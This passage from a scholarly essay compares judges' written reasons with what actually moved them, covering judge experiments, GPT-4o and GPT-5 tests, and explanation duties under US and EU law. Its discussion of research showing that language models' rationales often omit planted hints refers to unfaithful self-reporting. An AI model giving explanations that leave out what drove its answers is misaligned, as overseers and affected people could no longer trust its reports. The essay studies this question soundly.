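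Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that the realists had confused how a judge reaches a decision with whether she can justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists will judge it by experiment. Similarly, Hutcheson's hunch does no harm if he then checks it against the law and gives it up when the law does not support it. Hildebrandt relies on much the same distinction in her story about the judge's breakfast. Both arguments are weakest in close cases that a judge could soundly decide either way.

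Peters partly defends hunches, arguing that professional training turns rules people once applied slowly and consciously into quick intuitions. An experienced judge may therefore be certain of an answer but have forgotten the reasons she originally had for it. Her hunch would be opaque even to her, but it would still be a response to good reasons. We can find out whether judges' hunches are like this only by seeing what changes them.

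### What people report about themselves

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In one study, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. They gave quality as their reason, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. This suggests that the participants were relying on common beliefs about what influences people, not on direct knowledge of their own thinking. In the choice-blindness experiments, people similarly gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. But all these researchers designed their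 tasks to produce mistakes, and their participants were not professionals whose job is to give reasons.

Judges might be less prone to bias. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that gruesome descriptions of harm influenced judges and attorneys less than they influenced other people.

### Two generals and two precedents

The best-known test with real judges is by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that the army was killing civilians. Both sides agreed that he had not directed this help specifically at the crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law on aiding and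 abetting required such specific direction. If it did, they had to acquit him.

Each judge received a case with one of two defendants, chosen at random. Ante Horvat, a Croat, regretted the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had told the trial court that his only regret was that the war had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. Neither man's later attitude was relevant to whether he had committed the crime. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal that supported opposite answers to the legal question. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

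The votes listed in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* show the opposite.

| Convictions upheld | Precedent supported conviction | Precedent supported acquittal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, the sympathetic defendant | 4 of 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković, the unsympathetic defendant | 7 of 7 | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 11 of 18 (61%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 32 |

The precedent had no detectable effect, but 20 of the 32 judges discussed it in their written reasons. None of them gave the defendant's character as a ground for the decision.

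The appendix reproduces everything the judges wrote. Most of it looks respectable when read one judge at a time, and the pattern appears only when one compares the two defendants. All five judges who mentioned the precedent that supported conviction in Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who mentioned it in Horvat's case did. The other three treated the question as still open, for example, or pointed out that the earlier defendant had been at the scene of the crime.

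Some judges set a precedent aside as dicta, remarks that the earlier court did not need for its decision and that therefore bind nobody. One judge dismissed the precedent in Vuković's favour on this ground and upheld his conviction. Another judge, given the opposite precedent, also called it dicta but wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law", and upheld the conviction too. Lawyers regard both moves as legitimate, and neither judge was inconsistent, because each made only one of them.

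If these judges were typical, nearly half of all judges would have voted differently had they received the other defendant, but the experiment cannot show which ones. A judge who acquitted Horvat might have acquitted Vuković too, and her written reasons might accurately reflect what moved her.

It also can't show how sympathy affected the votes. Some judges may have decided that Horvat deserved to go free and then looked for an argument. Others may have liked him and so, without noticing, found his lawyers' brief more convincing. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* describes a study in which sympathy unconsciously affected how judges interpreted the law, and telling them to follow the plain meaning of the text reduced the effect. A judge influenced in this way gives a legal reason that did help persuade her, but her opinion is incomplete because it omits her sympathy, much like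 a letter that tells Ana about her defaults and leaves out her low income.

The study was small, with only 32 judges. Three of them seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting these votes still leaves a gap of about 40 percentage points. The precedents were only persuasive, so the judges were free to reject them. The two generals also differed in nationality and in the army they had helped, so character may not explain the whole gap. One judge did mention Horvat's regret ("whatever remorse he expresses after it was over") before upholding his conviction.

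### A smaller effect in later studies

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from seven countries, including the original American results. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often, but by only nine percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Because that figure includes the American results, the effect must have been smaller in the other countries. The original gap of 45 points is therefore a poor guide to how much sympathy influences judges in general.

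This larger study also tested more directly whether judges' reasons reveal what moved them. The strongest precedent for acquittal had the same facts as the judges' own case, yet judges upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often with it than with the precedent for conviction. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was eleven points. Chance could explain both differences. If the precedents that judges discussed had usually decided their votes, the second difference should have been much larger.

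Chinese judges showed the opposite mismatch. They are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) note in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* that most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. Yet Spamann and colleagues report that precedent did affect the Chinese judges when their results were analysed separately. An influence missing from a judgment is therefore not always improper, since the judges may have learned something useful from the earlier case and been unable to say so.

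Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, found no effect of sympathy in an experiment with an ordinary American case. They asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. The injured passenger's pain, scarring and similar losses came to $750,000. Nebraska law would give her all of it, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Those sitting in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

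The judges chose the legally correct state only 52 per cent of the time. Whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic made no detectable difference. The judges did seem to dislike the cap, since the law required it in 46 per cent of cases and they applied it in 31 per cent. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to a badly injured woman. They also warn against treating every departure as an error, because the South Dakota test leaves judges some discretion.

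### Writing reasons before and after deciding

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges justify decisions influenced by improper factors. Their experiments with serving Chinese judges confirmed that such factors could affect decisions and found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise the result. This supports the suspicion, raised by Spamann and Klöhn's results, that an opinion can be legally competent because its author is skilled at defending whatever she has decided. The experiments do not show how often this happens in real judgments.

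In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that an irrelevant influence affected Chinese judges significantly less if they had to write down their reasons before deciding. Making them wait and think had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from the extra thought rather than the writing. When judges delegated the writing, as many do to their clerks, their biases grew stronger.

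These results show that having to write reasons can change the decision, which complicates the claim that reasons are mere decoration. Bar-Ilan University also reports that judges who must justify their decisions in writing rely more on legal norms and less on their own sense of fairness. But the benefit depends on who writes the reasons and when. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model drafts reasons for it, and the judges revise the draft. This resembles the delegation that made bias worse in Liu's experiment, though a language model may not have the same effect as a clerk.

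### The parole boards and their meals

Writers often cite a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues as evidence that irrelevant things influence judges. In more than 1,000 decisions, the boards ruled for prisoners about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65 per cent. Many people concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

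Critics dispute this because the order of cases was not random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that scheduling could produce a similar pattern. Favourable decisions take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will have more refusals at the end of a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect remained when they accounted for legal representation. Their study may still have detected some effect of fatigue, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment in which defendants are assigned to judges at random.

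### The same cases before a language model

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested each combination of defendant and precedent 25 times. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported conviction, but in only about half the runs when the precedent supported acquittal. The defendant's character made no significant difference.

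In this respect, GPT-4o resembled students more than judges. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making*, 2024). The precedent strongly affected the students' votes, but the defendant did not. This is some evidence against the idea that judges absorb legal rules into their hunches through experience, since the students followed the legal materials more closely than the judges did. A realist might answer that judges learn when following the rules would be unjust, though it is hard to see how Horvat's later good works made him less guilty.

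The comparison between GPT-4o and the judges is imperfect. The trial judgment was too long to give the model along with everything else, so GPT-4o used its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. One hundred runs of one model are also very different from one hundred judges. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, the statistics measure how stable GPT-4o's answers are, whereas the differences between judges reflect their different lives.

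The two researchers then gave GPT-5, a newer model, the complete original documents from the car accident case. It chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models, including the older GPT-4o, avoided the cap on damages much as the judges had.

Posner and Saran considered training GPT-4o further on published opinions to make it behave more like a human judge. They decided against it partly because the judges' written rationales never mention sympathy, so a model could not learn from them that sympathy matters. They suspect that language models have learned the "official story", in which judges follow the law. If so, a model that learns from judges' reasons may follow those reasons more closely than the judges who wrote them did.

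That would still not show that the model's own written reasons are faithful. The model gave a short rationale with each decision, but the experiment found no significant effect of sympathy that the rationale could have left out. The rationales may have omitted other influences, as models' explanations often do when researchers plant hints in the instructions. Posner made a similar point in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). He said that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

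### Are judges and machines equally opaque?

In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, people felt they understood human decisions better than algorithmic ones. When they had to explain how the decision-maker reached a decision, they lost more confidence in their understanding of humans than of algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume other humans do the same. Readers who find a judge's opinion easy to follow may therefore have learned less about the judge than they think.

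The experiments with judges support part of the defenders' claim by showing that a trained professional can write a sincere, competent opinion without mentioning something that affected her vote. In the first American study, thirteen of the fifteen judges in Vuković's case upheld his conviction. About six would have done so if they had treated him as other judges treated Horvat, so roughly seven of the thirteen votes probably depended on the differences between the two men. None of the thirteen mentioned Vuković's remarks about the war.

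In Young's tests, most of the language models' final answers left out the planted hint. A judge's opinion is more like a final answer than a reasoning trace, since nobody sees the thoughts that came before it. People and models can both omit what influenced them, but we can't tell from these figures which does it more, because the estimate of seven votes comes from a tiny sample and the hints in Young's tests concerned multiple-choice questions. A judge also has a strong motive to leave out a factor that she knows she should ignore.

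The experiments may also have made judges look less constrained than they are at work. The participants decided alone and anonymously, with no higher court to review the result, and those in the war-crimes study were dealing with an unfamiliar area of law. One judge complained that the outcome might have been completely different with the usual time for review. In ordinary courts, colleagues and appeal judges can catch a bad argument, although they would have found little to object to in most of the opinions about Horvat and Vuković.

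Each judge decided only one version of the case, so these studies can't test Peters's claim that people later live up to the reasons they give. A judge who called a precedent dicta in Vuković's case might have felt bound to do the same in a sympathetic defendant's case. To test this, researchers could give each judge several cases, show her first opinion to other people and measure how much it helped them predict her later votes. Mayne and colleagues have scored language models in a similar way. Scoring judges on comparable cases would show whether their reasons are a better guide to their later decisions than a model's are to its own.

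## Whether the law asks for the actual grounds of a decision

An appeals court can uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge never considered, but an American court can uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. If the law let Ana's bank give any good reason for its decision, the bank could comply by sending her an unfaithful explanation of its model's output. The same explanation would be unlawful if the bank had to state the grounds on which it acted.

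Lawyers use "actual grounds" in more than one sense. They often mean the grounds an official stated at the time, which may differ from the considerations that led her to decide. Some rules only stop officials from changing their reasons later, while others require the reasons to be true.

### Decisions that any good reason can support

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule for ordinary appeals. A higher court must uphold a correct result even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". Suppose a judge dismisses a claim because she misread the contract, but the claimant also sued two years too late. Sending the case back for her to dismiss it again for lateness would waste everybody's time.

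The Supreme Court also regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress did not state, as Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. In Whren v. United States (1996), it ruled that a traffic offence justifies stopping a driver even if the police's actual motive is to look for drugs.

Courts also limit how far lawyers can question officials about their thinking. In United States v. Morgan (1941), lawyers had asked the Secretary of Agriculture how closely he had studied the record and how much he had consulted his staff before setting the fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned in that way, and held that the questioning should not have been allowed. This rule restricts evidence about motives but does not make motives irrelevant. It also seems a poor reason for refusing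 to examine a model. Questioning a minister takes up his time and may make his staff less frank with him, whereas a bank can run a model on altered files with little burden on anyone.

An appeals court may supply a new reason for a decision only on a question that it has the power to decide. If the result depends on a fact that only a jury can find, and the jury has not found it, the appeals court can't find that fact itself. The Supreme Court used this limit to explain why it treats agencies differently.

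### Reasons that come too late

In Chenery, a utility company called Federal was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC was considering the plans, Federal's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, which would have given them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC found that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest. Other shareholders could exchange theirs for new stock. The SEC said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

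The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The SEC then offered a better argument. It said that managers have a special advantage because they control the timing of a reorganisation, and that its own long experience justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that Congress had given the SEC broad powers to protect the public. But the SEC had not used those powers in making this order, and the Court would judge the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

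The Court was protecting the division of authority between courts and agencies. Congress had given the judgment about fairness to the SEC, so a court that supplied the missing reason would have been making the SEC's decision for it. The justices did not ask what the commissioners privately thought. An agency that recorded an acceptable reason when it made its decision would have passed this test even if its members did not believe it.

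After the managers won, the SEC reconsidered, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* recounts, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new order. The managers gained little from their win, but the SEC had to decide the case on the new ground, and they had a chance to attack it.

Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020) applied the rule to a decision that affected many more people. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Its acting head relied on the attorney general's opinion that the programme was illegal. Nine months later her successor wrote a second memorandum that added policy reasons, which the Supreme Court refused to consider. Under the rule, an agency may explain its original reasoning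 more fully, or make a fresh decision for new reasons, but it may not defend the old decision with new reasons. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule was aimed at arguments lawyers invent during a lawsuit, and that the head of a department should be free to explain its position.

English courts follow a similar rule. In the leading case, a man named Ermakov had moved with his family from Greece to London and asked Westminster council for housing. The council refused, saying in its letter that it did not accept his account of harassment in Greece. When he sued, the officer responsible swore that his real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if the account was true. In November 1995 the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. It held that evidence of this kind should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

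So the late reason may well have been the true one. The stated reason did not save the decision either, so the court was not preferring a false reason to a true one. Ermakov had to rely on the letter when deciding whether to sue, and the council could not be allowed to answer his challenge by replacing the reason it gave there. German law is more lenient and lets an authority supply a missing statement of reasons during a lawsuit, up to the end of the last hearing on the facts.

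Under these rules, even a faithful post hoc explanation may come too late. Suppose a benefits office rejects Parent A's claim, gives no reason except a low score, and runs SHAP for the first time when he sues. The office could argue that it was only elucidating its reliance on the score, which is a fair description if the model really did weigh the features that way. But if the SHAP report introduced a ground that nobody at the office had considered, an English or American court might refuse to uphold the decision on that ground. The office could avoid this problem by producing the explanation before it decided, even if the explanation were unfaithful.

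### Reasons that must be true

Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) concerned a reason that was both timely and adequate. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since his first weeks in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

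The Supreme Court held that Ross could reasonably have added the question on the evidence before him. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the stated reason appeared to be invented. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before rejected an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The government soon dropped the question.

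Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) is the clearest American authority against rationalisation by an agency, but its scope is narrow. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. Commerce Secretary Ross lost because his stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, seemed to have played almost no part in his decision. An agency that cites one real influence and omits three others would probably not lose on this ground.

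It is also unclear how the ruling applies to honest mistakes. An official who believes an unfaithful explanation from LIME and copies it into a letter has not contrived anything. Tests of a model could, however, reveal a mismatch between the stated and actual reasons far more directly than the emails and memoranda did in Ross's case. If the office says missing documents led to a rejection, but the model gives the same score when the documents are present, the stated reason did not produce the score.

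A discrimination case is an even closer parallel to the loan officer who finds Ana's defaults a week after refusing her. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), a newspaper dismissed a 62-year-old secretary, who sued for age discrimination. During the lawsuit the newspaper learned that she had copied confidential papers, for which it would have dismissed her anyway. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The discovery could limit her remedies, for example by ruling out her return to the job, but it could not make the earlier dismissal lawful.

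Olsen and colleagues report in *What's in the Box?* that under Danish law a decision's explanation must cover the whole decision, connect it to the circumstances of the case and be truthful. They take "truthful" to mean that it correctly sets out the grounds that "support the decision". That wording could cover a sound reason that played no part in the decision. But section 24 of the Danish Public Administration Act expressly requires officials who exercise discretion to state the main considerations that were decisive for them, which is hard to read as covering such a reason.

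The other laws that Olsen and colleagues survey contain similar language. German authorities must outline the essential reasons that gave rise to a decision, and EU institutions must give the considerations of fact and law that "determined the decision". Olsen and colleagues are right that none of these laws requires an agency to publish a model's weights. But an official can truthfully report which reasons determined a decision only if the decision was made for reasons.

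They could answer that the senior official who signs the draft makes the decision, so her reasons are the ones that count. That answer holds if she has read Parent A's file and would have rejected his claim without the model. It is weaker if she signs almost every draft unchanged, because the model's output, much more than her reasons, then determines which claims fail. Whether a Danish explanation is truthful may therefore depend on how she uses the system, which neither she nor Parent A could learn from reading the draft.

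### The factors that a lender actually scored

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

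The commentary gives the example of a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car. If the car's age was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. So the rule requires an explanation whether or not it would justify the refusal. A lender could not comply by using Zhou and Joachims' program, which searched for facts that would make a decision seem sensible, unless those facts happened to be the ones the lender had scored.

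Even this rule leaves the lender some choice in how to pick the principal reasons. Under the commentary, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose the bank with the formula income − debt²/10 had to write such a notice to Ana, and other applicants had the following averages.

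| | Points for income | Points for debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | −14.4 | 25.6 |
| Applicants who just reached 30 | 45 | −14 | 31 |
| All applicants | 41 | −4 | 37 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, Ana is 5 points short on income and 0.4 on debt, so her income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 1 point short on income and 10.4 on debt, so her debt is the main reason. Bordt and colleagues found the same problem of comparison groups with SHAP. Here it arises in a rule that lenders followed long before SHAP existed. Ana's bank could list both factors. But with fifty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine whether a factor is listed at all, because the commentary discourages giving more than four reasons.

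The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders could not use a complex model as an excuse for vague or missing reasons. It added in a footnote that because post hoc methods only approximate a model, a lender must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect their actual reason.

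The Bureau has since retreated from issuing such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders may now face less pressure to check their explanations, but their legal duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret. Applicants can bring their own suits under both.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

In Europe, Ana would rely mainly on Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR. Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. A bank can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or she explicitly consents. If a decision rests on the contract or her consent, she can give her view, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. Under Article 15, she can also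 request "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Hildebrandt reads as a means of contesting the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of 825 million euros for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

A bank might avoid both provisions by buying its scores from another company. In a German case, a bank refused a woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in the case note *OQ v. Land Hessen*). Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation, because the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had scored her and SCHUFA would not have had to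 tell her.

In February 2025, the Court considered what the explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. The information Dun & Bradstreet later sent her, however, suggested that her credit was good.

The Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. Merely sending her the algorithm is not enough. According to the law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a detailed description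 of every step in the process is not enough either, because she must be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision.

The words "actually applied" indicate that the GDPR requires the actual grounds of a decision. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) quote the Court as recognising "a genuine right to an explanation", but they leave open the partly moral question of whether an explanation must be faithful or may be a plausible approximation. Some approximation must be permissible, since the Court rejected the complete formula as unhelpful. But an explanation that names the wrong data or reverses their effect does not describe the procedure actually applied.

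Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, concludes that the right is feasible only with interpretable models, because nobody can guarantee that a post hoc method is accurate. This is a strong argument against sending Ana an unchecked LIME formula, but not against every account that comes after the output. If the bank reruns its own model on her file with a lower debt and reports the new result, the report is post hoc and also correct. In Chenery and Ermakov, a reason could fail simply because it came late. Under the GDPR, by contrast, people usually request the information after the decision, and what matters is that it describes what happened.

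A counterfactual about income could be correct and still leave out the effect of a postcode. The ruling entitles Ana to know which data the bank used and how it used them, which a single well-chosen counterfactual doesn't tell her.

Ana would also want to know whether the information is true. The official summary of the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) lists "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among the issues in the case. The Court did not give the customer the algorithm to check herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Ana might therefore have an examiner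 who could see both the explanation and the model, but the authority's task is to balance her rights against the company's secrets, and it may not have the staff to test a model.

### Article 86 and the pending amendments

These GDPR rights depend on a decision being fully automated. If a loan officer at Ana's bank seriously reconsiders each score, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, and Ana may lose the explanation that comes with it. The SCHUFA ruling would help her if the bank relied heavily on the score, though that case concerned a score produced by a company other than the lender.

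Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions in which a person uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. Ana could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her such a right.

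It is unclear whether Article 86 requires the operative grounds. A bank might write that the model produced a risk score, that an officer considered the score along with the file, and that he refused the loan because of two defaults. The letter describes the system's role and states the main elements of the officer's decision, but Ana would not learn what drove the score. If the officer followed the score, whatever drove it was arguably a main element of the decision. That seems the better reading where he adds little of his own, but Article 86 contains no equivalent of "actually applied". CMS reported in March 2025 that a national court had referred questions about the article to the Court of Justice.

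EU lawmakers have been revising both laws. In June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so a bank might argue that it does not have to answer Ana before then.

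The European Commission proposed the changes to the GDPR separately, in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Ana's bank would benefit from that change, since people can also decide whether to approve loans.

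Member states resisted the changes to Article 22, and an early compromise text appears to have dropped them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position in October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that final negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The amendments were therefore not yet law, and Ana could still rely on Article 22 in its original form.

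### Whether judges must believe their reasons

Judges also have to give reasons, but courts rarely ask whether those reasons were the actual grounds for the decision. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges have a moral duty to believe the reasons they give. Micah Schwartzman argues in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that they do, because people subject to a court's power are entitled to a justification, and a judge who publishes an argument she considers unsound only pretends to give them one. On his view, she must believe that her published reasons justify the result, but she need not disclose everything that led her to it.

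In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), Mathilde Cohen separates the duty to give reasons from a duty to believe them, and argues that legal decision-makers may sometimes offer reasons they do not hold. This is easier to accept when several judges decide a case together. Three judges may agree on a result for different reasons and sign an opinion that none of them would have written alone. Lower courts will follow the opinion, and lawyers can find its weak points, without knowing what any of the three privately thought.

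But lawyers also use opinions to predict what a court will do next. If a court's actual reason differs from the one it published, a lawyer who relies on the opinion may give bad advice, much as Goose would misjudge Maverick's flying in Babic and Cohen's example. The permissive view works best if the judges will treat the published reason as binding in later cases, even if they decided this one for a different reason.

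Sincerity is also a weaker standard than faithfulness. A judge who upheld Vuković's conviction may have been convinced by her own argument about the precedent and never noticed that she disliked him. She would meet Schwartzman's standard, yet her opinion would omit the dislike that changed her vote. The bank's staff may also sincerely believe a SHAP report that overlooks the postcode. Regulation B requires more than sincerity. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons breaks the rule even if it believed them, unless the inaccuracy came from a clerical slip or similar error.

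This difference is easier to defend than it may seem. A bank can rerun its model to check a reason, but judges can't check their own thinking this way. Colleagues and appeal courts can reject a judge's bad argument, whereas most refused applicants have only a letter.

### What the bank may write to Ana

Suppose the model ignored Ana's two defaults and refused her because of her postcode. An employee then finds the defaults, which would have been enough to refuse her, and writes her a letter saying that the bank refused her because of them. Some of the rules above apply only to courts or public bodies, but we can still ask which of them the letter would satisfy if they all applied to the bank.

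| Rule | Would the letter be acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | Yes, if the defaults are a sufficient legal ground |
| Chenery and Ermakov | Not if the bank had first given a different reason, or none |
| Department of Commerce v. New York | No, if Ana can show that the bank invented the reason |
| Danish duty to give reasons | No, because the defaults decided nothing |
| Regulation B | No, because it omits the principal factor and names one that the model did not score |
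| GDPR, Article 15 | No, because it misdescribes which data the bank used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not, if the bank simply followed the score |

The bank can still use the defaults if it withdraws the first refusal, has an officer consider the file without the postcode, and bases a new decision on those defaults. The SEC did much the same after Chenery. The GDPR allows something similar by letting Ana demand that a person intervene.

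A more realistic letter would be true but incomplete. Suppose the defaults added 0.3 to Ana's score, her low income 0.2 and her postcode 0.05. Under Regulation B, the bank could probably name the defaults and the income and omit the postcode as a minor factor. The ruling in Department of Commerce v. New York would not help her either, because the stated reasons were real. She has a better claim to hear about the postcode under the GDPR, which entitles her to know which of her data the bank used and how. But the Court of Justice also requires a concise explanation, so a bank with hundreds of features will have to leave something out. A small average influence may be the only visible sign of discrimination, and nobody has yet settled how small an influence must be before a bank may omit it.

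Even if Ana wins, she may not get the loan. Westminster council had to decide Ermakov's case again, but it could have refused him again for the reason it had given too late. A lender that sends false reasons may owe damages in the United States, or may have to send a truthful explanation in Europe. The explanation may be more useful to Ana than damages, because it could give her the evidence she needs to challenge the refusal itself.

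## Automated reasoning in courts and legal prediction

Ana's bank used its model to predict whether she would repay, which is not a legal question, but other systems now deal with legal questions. A few companies sell software that predicts how a court will rule, and some judges and officials use language models to draft rulings. These predictions can be right without including any legal reasons. A drafted ruling may include many good legal reasons that played no part in the decision.

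### Predicting a judgment and giving one

McBride reports in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* that researchers used machine learning to predict judgments as early as 1974. Research has grown quickly since 2015, and some systems are more than 90 per cent accurate. Senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed the use of such systems.

Suppose Ana sues the bank over the disputed phone bills, and her lawyer's software gives her a 20 per cent chance of winning. That estimate may reflect a tendency of local judges to side with banks, or the fact that people who sue over small sums often miss a deadline. Her lawyer would want to know this, just as anyone betting on the outcome of Hildebrandt's imaginary murder trial would want to know about the judge's breakfast. But a judge can't rule against Ana on the ground that judges usually rule against people like her. Earlier decisions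 may bind him because of what the courts held in them, not because of how often one side won.

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Data-Driven Prediction of Judgment*, argues that using predictions of judgments to inform the law may change the law. She argues that modern law works through texts with performative effects, which roughly means that the right words from the right person change someone's legal position. For example, a court can change what Ana owes by declaring that she owes nothing, but a forecast that the court will probably do so has no effect on her debt.

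Forecasts can still affect the law indirectly, by influencing how judges write and what lawyers and their clients expect. McBride calls this an "effect on legal effect". Ana's lawyer may see the 20 per cent forecast and advise her to drop the case. If other lawyers do the same, no court will decide whether "default" covers a disputed bill, and the next version of the software will be trained on records in which nobody has won with that argument.

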